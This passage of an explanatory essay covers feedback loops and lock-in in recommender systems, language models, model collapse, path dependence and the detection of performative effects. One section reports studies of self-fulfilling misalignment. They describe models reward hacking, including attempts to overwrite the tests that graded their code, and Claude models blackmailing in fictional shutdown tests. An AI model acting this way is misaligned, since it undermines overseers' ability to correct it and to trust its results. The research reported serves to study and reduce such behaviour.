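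The accusation is more serious when the people harmed by an omission cannot get the measure changed. In California they could, but Senate Bill 743 came 43 years after the environmental act and changed the measure only for environmental review. Burr and colleagues' concession therefore depends on who can revise the measures. At the junction, a pedestrian's complaint might be the first evidence that the grade omitted something, but it would have no effect unless the officials who set the grade had to respond to it.

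## Recommenders and language models that learn from their own influence

A video site judges its recommendations largely by what people watch, and people mostly watch what the site shows them. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes this loop in three stages. The platform collects data on what people choose, trains a model on it, and uses the model to decide what people see next. The loop is slower with language models. People read a chatbot's answers, the answers influence some of what they write and prefer, and developers train the next version on that writing and those preferences.

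Some of this feedback occurs even if nobody's taste changes. A viewer can't click on a video the site never displayed, so the site's records have gaps like those in police records of unpatrolled streets. The feedback is stronger if seeing something also makes people like it more.

### When exposure changes taste

*Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) models one user and a fixed list of items. The system shows a few items at a time, and the user is more likely to click on the more interesting ones. The paper defines a positive feedback loop as unlimited growth in the overall strength of the user's interests. Earlier work had argued that this would happen under mild assumptions unless the supply of items kept growing at least in proportion to time. The 2021 paper shows that certain kinds of random variation in the user's interests also prevent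 it.

An invented example shows how such a loop can depend on a threshold. A site offers videos about politics and cooking, and x measures how much more a viewer likes politics. Politics makes up a share s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) of what the site displays, so a viewer with no preference sees equal amounts of both. Each week the viewer's preference changes from x to

(1 − b)x + a(2s − 1),

where a is the effect of exposure on taste and b is the rate at which interest fades. Near an equal split, this multiplies a small preference by about 1 − b + a/2. If b is 0.1 and a is 0.15, the factor is 0.975 and the preference dies away. If a is 0.3, the factor is 1.05 and the preference grows. A viewer who starts with 52 per cent politics then ends up with 93 per cent, while one who starts with 48 per cent ends up with 7. The site would predict both viewers' choices well, and its records would suggest that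 it had found two people with opposite tastes.

Boredom works against this loop. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations. Curmei (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, simulated three psychological effects: people come to like what is familiar, repeat what has rewarded them, and get used to pleasures. Each effect produced different behaviour. In one example, measures of engagement and diversity could not show whether the system was serving people well.

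### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments have mostly found small effects of recommendations on political attitudes. In an experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users during the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They detected no effect on eight measures of attitudes, including polarisation. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on X in 2024, when they used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down people's feeds. After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

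YouTube's recommendations may even make people's viewing less partisan. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real users, then had some of the bots follow only the site's recommendations. On average, those bots watched less partisan content than the users went on to choose. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that systematic reviews have not yet reached a definite conclusion about whether recommenders create echo chambers.

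These experiments tested how a feed affects people over days or months, but not what happens when a platform retrains on the changed behaviour. In the video example, even a weak effect of exposure can start the loop if interest fades slowly enough, because the preference grows whenever a is more than twice b. So a short trial that finds a small value of a doesn't rule out a loop unless it also measures how long the change lasts. Pappalardo and colleagues add that, as in tests of navigation apps, the change can affect the control group.

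### A chatbot that counts its users' beliefs twice

Recommenders give each person a different feed, but developers mostly train a chatbot on the combined preferences of all its users, so the chatbot could draw a whole population towards one view. Qiu and colleagues propose that feedback between language models and their users will eventually lead people to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.

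In their formal model, one language model and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each makes one noisy observation per round and forms a private estimate. The certainty of that estimate, p, is the inverse of its variance and grows in proportion to the number of observations. Each also holds a combined belief that takes account of what others believe, with certainty q:

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W·q(t).

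W is a table showing how much each party trusts another's belief. An entry of 0 means that one party ignores the other's belief, and 1 means that it accepts the other's stated certainty in full. The language model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂, and users do not talk to one another. The combined belief is an average of the available estimates, weighted by these certainties.

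The trouble is that everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. A user treats the chatbot's answer as independent, although it already includes the user's own earlier belief. The chatbot's training treats the user's belief as independent too, although it includes the chatbot's earlier answer. Each trip around this loop takes two rounds and multiplies the borrowed certainty by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues proved that if this product is above 1, everyone's belief is certain to settle on a false value. At 1 or below, beliefs approach the truth. (The theorem as printed refers to the private estimates, which always approach the truth, but the proof concerns the combined beliefs.)

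With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. If the product is 1.1, the borrowed certainty grows about 14,000-fold over 200 rounds, while the evidence from observations grows only 200-fold. A new observation then has almost no influence.

However, "false" here only means not exactly right. In that example, with equal trust in both directions, the settled belief would typically miss the truth by about a fiftieth of the error in a single observation, because the errors in 100 people's early observations largely cancel out. It would miss by more if people trusted the chatbot more, or if the early observations were all wrong in the same direction. Having millions of users would not by itself make the threshold easy for a chatbot to cross, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each individual's opinion less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking and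 knowledge that models acquire independently of their users could also counteract the loop.

They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority formed its view from their opinions, and they updated those opinions after consulting it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

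This result shows that the loop can produce agreement among copies of a language model, but the set-up made agreement likely. The instructions described the authority as an expert and required each simulated person to take "a unambiguous stance", which discourages moderate answers. The simulated people received no new evidence that could have changed their opinions. Since one model played every part, its leanings might also have drawn the opinions together.

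### Diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website offering access to ChatGPT's models. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a hierarchy, and focused on those related to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest group in the hierarchy that contains both concepts in a pair. It equals 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a hierarchy of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest group for every pair contained 1,000 concepts.

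Over the year, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The results were clearer at the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If the newer version had learned from more recent human data, the loop should make diversity fall faster after the switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates. Most other measures showed the same change, though one showed an upward turn at one of the switches.

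The evidence was weaker when the researchers followed individuals among the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for factors such as language and time. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant, and the change in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version might, for instance, have attracted people with a narrower set of tasks.

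The measure also records what people ask about, which can change while their beliefs stay the same. Someone who starts using a chatbot only for essays on one religious text will score as less diverse, yet may hold the same views as before. So the study gives tentative evidence that conversations narrowed after updates, but no evidence of a lasting loss of diversity in beliefs. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To detect a lasting loss, such an experiment would have to survey people's beliefs, then survey them again long after the alterations ended.

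### Training on generated text

Training a model on text that an earlier model wrote can create a feedback loop without changing anyone's mind. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) showed that repeating this makes a model's output less varied and eventually unlike the original text, which is called model collapse.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains one cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die that matches those ten rolls. The new die can never produce a 2, and neither can any die copied from it. Ten rolls of a fair die leave out at least one number 73 per cent of the time. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), language models lose uncommon facts and phrases first, and their average performance can look stable while this happens. A developer who tracked only average scores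 might therefore miss the early loss.

Whether the loss continues depends partly on whether the original data are kept. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from 1,000 real measurements, with an expected squared error of E. A second researcher generates 1,000 artificial measurements from that estimate and calculates a new average. If this process repeats and each researcher discards all earlier data, each new estimate adds another E, so the tenth has an expected squared error of 10E.

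If each generation instead keeps all earlier data, the newest batch makes up half the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. The added errors are E/4, E/9, E/16 and so on, and the total never exceeds π²/6 times E, or about 1.64E. This limit gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. The error stays bounded even though the share of real data falls to 1 per cent by the hundredth generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that accumulating data prevents collapse rather than delaying it.

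*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that a mixture of real and synthetic data gives worse results than the same amount of real data, while the accumulation papers examine whether errors grow without limit. In the averaging example, generated data can raise the error, but by no more than 64 per cent, so both sides could be right.

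Keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse, though. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse severely despite it. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) gives theoretical support for cleaning data, watermarking generated text and filtering output, and also identifies conditions under which these methods fail.

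*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined more than 5 million pages. Hardly any pages from before 2022 contained AI-generated text, but by August 2026 almost a quarter did. This text was least common on the pages most central to the web's network of links. A developer who favours those pages when gathering training data may therefore collect less AI-generated text than the overall figure suggests.

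It is unclear how well the theory describes this situation. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that formal analyses follow a single chain of models, each learning from the one before, whereas thousands of actual models share the same sources. *Position* (2025) argues that the future share of real data matters to the debate, but that collapse isn't inevitable even if that share falls towards zero. *Dream machine* (2026), one author's account of AI and the creative economy, calls the published evidence on collapse in released models mixed as of mid-2026. Collapse is well established in experiments that repeatedly train models on generated data alone, but developers don't have to train models that way.

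### Forecasts of misbehaviour in the training text

People have written a great deal about AI systems that might deceive their makers or seek power. Developers include some of this writing in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and later train the model to act as an AI assistant. If the model has learned from these forecasts that AI assistants misbehave, it may be more likely to misbehave itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

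*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and only the material about AI differed between them. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs that behaved either badly or well. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

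The synthetic documents covered situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
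| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned answers on both sets of questions, which suggests that existing writing about AI has an effect. The extra text about bad behaviour had a weaker effect, raising the rate of misaligned answers by six points on questions with matching documents and not at all on the others. A score of 51 per cent does not indicate a general preference for misbehaving, because each question had two options and random choice would give 50 per cent. The extra text about good behaviour had by far the largest effect.

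Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra text about bad behaviour was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. In some other versions, where the researchers added such text only late in pretraining, misalignment remained higher after post-training.

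OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers used about 340 million tokens of them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the model to reason. On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the model trained on documents about good AIs did not differ consistently from the one trained on documents about bad AIs. In conversations, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither.

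In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its users would not want (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack but gave no demonstrations. In the largest model tested, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent. Documents that said Claude never reward hacks lowered it to 3.5 per cent. Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code.

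However, some influence may remain after the behaviour disappears. Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking and trained them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. Models that had earlier been trained on text about Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack became substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

Later training can also override an expectation that a model learned from text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which tested models of up to about 110 billion parameters, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach one model that dispatchers of trading ships should follow a charter rather than maximise profit. After further training on examples compatible with either aim, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of those examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13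 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. A model that had learned to maximise profit was similarly easy to shift towards the charter.

These results give some support to the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more. The organisation has a stake in the question, since it published *AI 2027*, a scenario about dangerous AI that Tice and colleagues used as a source for test questions.

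But post-training does not cover every situation. Some Claude models used blackmail in fictional tests where they faced shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

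Warnings about AI misbehaviour can also be partly self-defeating. They may teach a model to expect misbehaviour, but they also lead developers to test for it and train against it. The experiments show that text about AI can change a trained model's behaviour, which is half of the loop. In the other half, people write about one model's misbehaviour and developers train the next model on what they wrote. A developer could test for this loop by training two versions of a new model, one with reports of its predecessor's misbehaviour and one without, and giving both the same post-training.

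## Why a locked-in state is hard to leave

Most people who type in English use a keyboard layout from the 1870s. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether that layout is a costly mistake that nobody can undo or is simply good enough to keep. The same question applies to any claim that a predictive system has locked a city or a hospital into a bad state. Part of the answer lies in what keeps the state in place, because each cause needs a different remedy.

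### Equipment that still works

Suppose a city's traffic-control system costs £3 million a year to run. A new system that does the same job would cost £2 million a year to run and another £3 million a year to pay off. The city sensibly keeps the old system until it wears out, unless the full cost of a new one falls below the old one's running cost. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial form of path dependence because it lasts only as long as the equipment.

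The British engineer George Stephenson took the railway gauge, or track width, of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a wider one. The gauge has lasted because new track and wheels have to fit those already in use, and a railway almost never replaces both at once. Its trains also run on its neighbours' lines, so the railways would all have to change together. Sunk investment cannot explain why the gauge has lasted so long, because none of the original track or wheels remain in use.

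### Arthur's model of adoption

A track gauge becomes more useful to each railway as more railways adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how increasing returns can let chance determine which technology becomes dominant and remains so. He published the best-known version of the model in 1989.

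People arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts technology A or technology B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. In this small version with invented numbers, a is the number of people who have already adopted A, and b is the number who have already adopted B.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To someone who prefers A | 10 + a | 7.5 + b |
| To someone who prefers B | 7.5 + a | 10 + b |

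Each person picks whichever is worth more on arrival. The same ten people produce opposite results if they arrive in reverse order:

| Preferences, in order of arrival | Choices | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| A A B A A B B B B A | A A B A A A A A A A | A 9, B 1 |
| A B B B B A A B A A | A B B B B B B B B B | A 1, B 9 |

In the first row, A has four adopters and B has one when the sixth person arrives. That person prefers B, but A is now worth 11.5 to them and B only 11, so they choose A. Everyone after them also chooses A. Nobody makes a mistake, and an observer who knew all ten people's preferences but not their order could not have predicted the winner.

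In Arthur's 1989 example, people choose between technologies A and B. Each person initially values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. A technology needs a lead of more than 20 adopters to win over everybody, which takes about 440 arrivals on average. Arthur proved that one technology will eventually reach that lead. Each technology's odds of winning depend on how strongly people hold their preferences. If A's supporters preferred it twice as strongly, B would need a lead of more than 40 to win them over, while A would still need more than 20, so A would win about two times in three. If adoption made a technology less attractive, as traffic does to a road, neither could gain a lasting lead and the market would tend towards an even split.

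After the first run of ten people, the next person who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 5.5 to choose it. If another fifty people adopted A first, the subsidy would have to exceed 55.5. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot revive a technology once the market has locked it out, but large ones can shift the whole market. A large enough push frees the high-car city in a similar way. Making B compatible with A may cost less than a subsidy. If people who adopted B could also use everything made for A, the popularity of A would no longer put B at a disadvantage.

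Neither technology is better for everyone in these examples, but in another of Arthur's examples the worse one wins. Technology A is worth 10 to each adopter at first, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adopters. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten. Everyone adopts A because each newcomer compares only the current values. But 100 people would get a total of 1,750 if they all adopted B, compared with 1,450 if they all adopted A.

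In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a company that owned B could profit by getting people to adopt it. The company could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each. For a little over 90 in total, B would become attractive enough to spread without further payments, and the company could recover the money from later adopters. This is a good reply when somebody owns the better technology and knows how it will improve. But Puffert points out that suppliers and users of a new technology often lack that foresight. Some alternatives, such as a city with less driving, also have no owner.

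### Coordination, lost alternatives and vested interests

Sometimes everyone knows which alternative is better but waits for others to switch. Imagine ten councils that use the same traffic model because they have to combine their results. A better model would be worth an extra £50,000 a year to each council if all ten used it, but a council that switched alone would lose £100,000 a year converting its data. So no council switches first, even if all ten privately favour the new model. They could switch without a subsidy if they made an agreement, such as a common date or a promise by each to switch if the others do. Arthur's adopters would find it harder to make such an agreement because most of them have not arrived yet.

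Lost skills and records are harder to restore by agreement. If every planner has trained on one traffic model, a council that wants another has to pay for retraining as well as software. Missing records can leave people unsure whether any earlier alternative was worth going back to. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have been preferable to petrol ones if engineers had developed them properly, and cites a 1970 NASA study that found a steam engine could match a conventional one on weight and fuel cost. Liebowitz and Margolis object to a similar claim about electric cars, because nobody can know what engineers would have learned from decades of work they never did. The best protection is to keep an alternative in use on a small scale, as a hospital does if it continues a treatment others have dropped.

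A state can also last because somebody profits from it. A reform might be worth £10 a year to each of a million residents but cost one supplier £4 million a year. The residents could compensate the supplier with £4 each a year and still come out ahead, but few would bother to organise the collection, while the supplier has a strong reason to lobby against the reform. A government could pay the compensation or overrule the supplier. Some arrangements are hard even for a government to change, because politicians may deliberately design a bargain that way so that their successors will keep it. Liebowitz and Margolis credit the economist Oliver Williamson with this point about political bargains.

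### The keyboard dispute

The usual keyboard layout, called QWERTY after its first six letters, has become the standard test of whether markets get stuck with inferior products. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent years rearranging the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. By the mid-1890s newer machines had other ways to avoid jams, and some had more sensible layouts. But touch typing had begun on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Rival manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits.

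David called QWERTY "the wrong system" based on American navy experiments in the 1940s with a layout by August Dvorak. According to the navy, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of the training within ten days. David argued that private employers had little incentive to pay for such training because typists could take the skill to another firm.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), a shorter version of their case, criticizes a navy study that compared the two. In that study, fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute, while eighteen who had more training on QWERTY improved by only 28 per cent. But the navy's report measured the Dvorak group's gain from single tests at the start and end,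 and the QWERTY group's from averages of four tests. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on the layout and, by one account, ran the experiment himself.

The navy's figure also undermines David's explanation of why employers did not retrain typists. If retraining pays for itself in ten days, a firm profits from it even when the typist leaves after a month.

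In a 1956 government test, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had extra training on QWERTY, and the government decided to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). The groups were small and the typists were experienced, so the test doesn't show which layout a beginner should learn. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent.

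Why QWERTY won is a separate question. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing instruction. Kay argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that the layout succeeded on technical merit. Kay counted how often someone typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would strike two neighbouring metal arms in succession, which risked a jam. These strikes would occur about once every 860 words with QWERTY, every 27 with Dvorak's layout and every 14 with alphabetical keys.

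Kay's count explains why QWERTY suited early typewriters, but not why people still use it. Computer users can change layouts in software, but few do. Either relearning takes too much effort or the benefit is too small, and the studies give some support to both explanations. QWERTY is therefore a plausible case of path dependence, though a poor example of an expensive mistake.

### Three degrees of path dependence

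Liebowitz and Margolis think that people slide from the modest claim that history matters to the much stronger claim that markets make avoidable mistakes. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better.
- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
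- In third-degree path dependence, people knew or could have known of a better and feasible alternative, then or later, and still did not take it.

They argue that only third-degree path dependence shows that a market has failed, and in 1995 they knew of no convincing case of it. Critics who claim to have found a case must name a particular alternative and show that its benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of getting everyone to switch.

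That is a useful discipline, but it can become circular. If the cost of organising a switch always counts, one can explain any failure to switch by saying the cost must have been too high. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replies that path dependence means only that a process never becomes independent of its history. Whether the result is inefficient is a separate question. Puffert adds that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses. A state could be efficient in total while one group bears the costs and another gets the benefits.

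Performative lock-in does not have to be third-degree path dependence, because a state can be hard to leave even if nobody has neglected a remedy. But anyone who wants a city to spend money on leaving such a state should be able to show that a better and affordable alternative exists. Critics of parking minimums can largely show this, since cities can repeal the rule at little cost and developers have often built less parking afterwards. The model of the imaginary high-car city does not yet show it. The model gives the size of the push needed to move the city out of its current state, but not what the push would cost or whether residents would be happier with less driving.

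The demand for proof is harder to meet for a predictive system than for a keyboard. Anyone can learn Dvorak's layout and time themselves, but the imaginary cancer centre has no current data on how the patients it stopped treating would do with radiotherapy. If its managers told critics to prove that treatment would be better, they would be asking for data that their own policy had stopped the centre from collecting. In such cases it is fairer to ask critics to propose an affordable test than to prove that an alternative works. The centre could compare survival in its old and new records at almost no cost. If its managers refused, they would be avoidably prolonging what began as an honest mistake.

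### The problem of many hands

Self-reinforcing mechanisms can trap even a single organisation with someone in charge (Sydow, 2009). But its head can at least order a change, which nobody can do when authority is divided.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where programmers, managers, suppliers and users can all contribute to one failure. The same division of work can make a harmful state last longer, as it could if the cancer centre had bought its survival model from a supplier and a regulator had approved it.

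| Party | Duty it meets | Why it does not change the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Provides a model that predicts survival accurately | Does not decide who gets treatment |
| Doctors | Follow the centre's guideline | Never see how the untreated patients would have done with treatment |
| Managers | Monitor the model's accuracy | See the accuracy improve |
| Regulator | Checks that the model performs as described | Does not review treatment decisions |

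All four could pass an audit while patients died unnecessarily. The managers can restore the treatment, but their figures give them no reason to. The patients' families have the strongest reason to want a change, but they do not know that radiotherapy would have helped and could not order it if they did. A doctor who quietly treated one patient against the guideline would risk a reprimand, and a single survivor would prove little. The policy is likely to last until somebody shows the managers evidence of the harm. In the Swarm, which has no such managers, even evidence might not be enough.

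### Whether "nobody chose it" is an excuse

David wrote that the larger system of typewriters, typists and typing schools was "nobody's design". A bad result can arise this way without a plan, but the phrase can also be used to excuse firms and agencies that foresaw the result and gained from it. Thompson argued that even when many people contribute to a result, individual officials can still be held responsible for their own contributions.

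The phrase suits the ten adopters in Arthur's model, who could not foresee the winner and did not try to influence it, but it suits companies less well. The Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur* says that a firm may get ahead "by chance or clever strategy". Liebowitz and Margolis describe how the makers of rival video recorders recruited partners and cut prices to make their own format the standard. A company that sets out to dominate a market has chosen that result, even if luck helped. Likewise, in the rent case, the excuse suits a landlord who bought RealPage's software only for its forecasts better than it suits RealPage, which designed features to limit price cuts.

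Responsibility is less clear-cut in British road planning. The transport ministry knew about induced traffic when it stopped counting it. If officials left it out to strengthen the case for roads they wanted, they were responsible for the omission and for the poor decisions that predictably followed, but not for every later decision that encouraged driving.

Officials can fairly defend a decision that was sensible on the evidence of its time, as in second-degree path dependence, because almost any result looks foreseeable afterwards. This defence weakens as evidence accumulates, because keeping a policy is also a decision. After the government's advisers confirmed in 1994 that new roads attract traffic, planners who left the extra traffic out of a forecast could no longer claim not to know this. Whatever the law requires of them, people who know about a harm that nobody chose to start are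 choosing to let it continue if they could reduce it but go on benefiting from it instead.

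## How lock-in is detected and undone

Managers can hardly act on a harm they have no evidence of, and the usual check, comparing predictions with outcomes, will not provide that evidence. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that decides who should receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, which rules out people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receive it. The model will still look accurate because these patients continue to die without the treatment.

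Even a correct prediction can keep people from learning what would have happened without it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from "operative" ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient to die, the records look the same whether or not the patient would have died anyway. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital has to compare similar patients who received different predictions or different treatment.

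### What existing records can show

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when an organisation can make this comparison from records it already has. They assume that predictions affect people's outcomes but not their recorded features. The quantity they want to learn is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted.

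A prediction's effect on outcomes is hard to detect because an ordinary model gives everyone with the same features the same prediction. Suppose a bank measures applicants' debt on a scale x from 0 to 1 and predicts that a share ŷ = x of them will default. The default rate in its records matches the prediction at every level of debt. Debt alone may cause the defaults, so that the rate is x. Or the higher interest rate that follows a bad score may cause half of them, so that the rate is 0.5x + 0.5ŷ. Both formulas fit the records perfectly because ŷ always equals x. But if the bank gave applicants with x = 0.4 a prediction of 0.1, 40 per cent of them would default under the first formula and only 25 per cent under the second.

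Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang proved that no amount of data of this kind can settle the question. They also found three conditions under which records can settle it:

- **Randomised predictions.** If the bank adds random noise to its predictions, applicants with equal debt receive different interest rates. The bank can then learn the effect of any prediction that an applicant had some chance of receiving.
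- **A model more complex than the process it predicts.** If debt affects default in a straight line but the bank's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the default rate must come from the predictions.
- **Predictions that come in steps.** If a hospital offers follow-up care to everyone with a risk score of at least 0.5, patients at 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly identical but receive different care. If 50 per cent of those just below the cutoff return to hospital and 40 per cent of those just above it do, the alert prevents about one return for every ten patients near the cutoff.

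In all three cases the organisation must have recorded which prediction each person received, and public datasets seldom include this. In simulations based on American census data, adding the recorded predictions to a new model's inputs made it much better at forecasting what would happen under a different model, and a small amount of noise was enough to produce this improvement. When none of the conditions held, adding the predictions made the forecasts worse.

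Randomised predictions give the most trustworthy answer. The argument from complexity depends on knowing that debt has a linear effect, which the bank's records cannot confirm. A comparison across a cutoff shows the effect only near the cutoff and can mislead if nurses raise scores to get care for patients they worry about. All three methods assume that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else, so they would fail for drivers who share a road.

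### Experiments and held-out groups

Smaller effects take larger experiments to detect. If the imaginary cancer centre gave radiotherapy to a random half of its next 160 patients with fast-growing tumours, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in survival from 20 per cent without treatment to 40 per cent with it. If the bank lowered the prediction from 0.4 to 0.3 for a random half of the applicants with x = 0.4, their default rate would fall from 40 to 35 per cent at most, and detecting that reduction would take about 3,000 applicants. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

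An organisation can instead hold out a group and decide its treatment without using the model. Fybish and Susnjak warn that this raises serious ethical concerns when the stakes are high, because people in the group lose any benefit the model brings. The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the model helps, and in the cancer centre the held-out patients would do better than those treated using the model. Where people affect one another, the organisation has to hold out whole areas. A police department, for example, could assign patrols in a few districts by rota and measure crime there with a victim survey.

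Fybish and Susnjak also describe CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method that tests whether a model or some outside event caused a change in the data. The operator must misclassify some cases on purpose, which few hospitals could accept. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes a gentler approach, in which a model gives less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and more to those of patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This leaves less data to learn from and, like the German study of coma patients, relies on patients whom doctors had some reason to treat.

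All these methods can show that predictions influence outcomes, but a small experiment may not detect lock-in. In the high-car city, lowering the forecast by one percentage point would lower car use by about two-thirds of a point. Planners would learn that their forecasts affect car use, but not that the city has another stable state at 28 per cent. To find it, they would have to make a much larger change or study a similar city with a different history.

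### Performative power

A regulator may want to know how much influence a firm's predictions have before deciding whether to investigate further. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for this:

P = the largest value, over all changes f the firm could make, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] over all people u.

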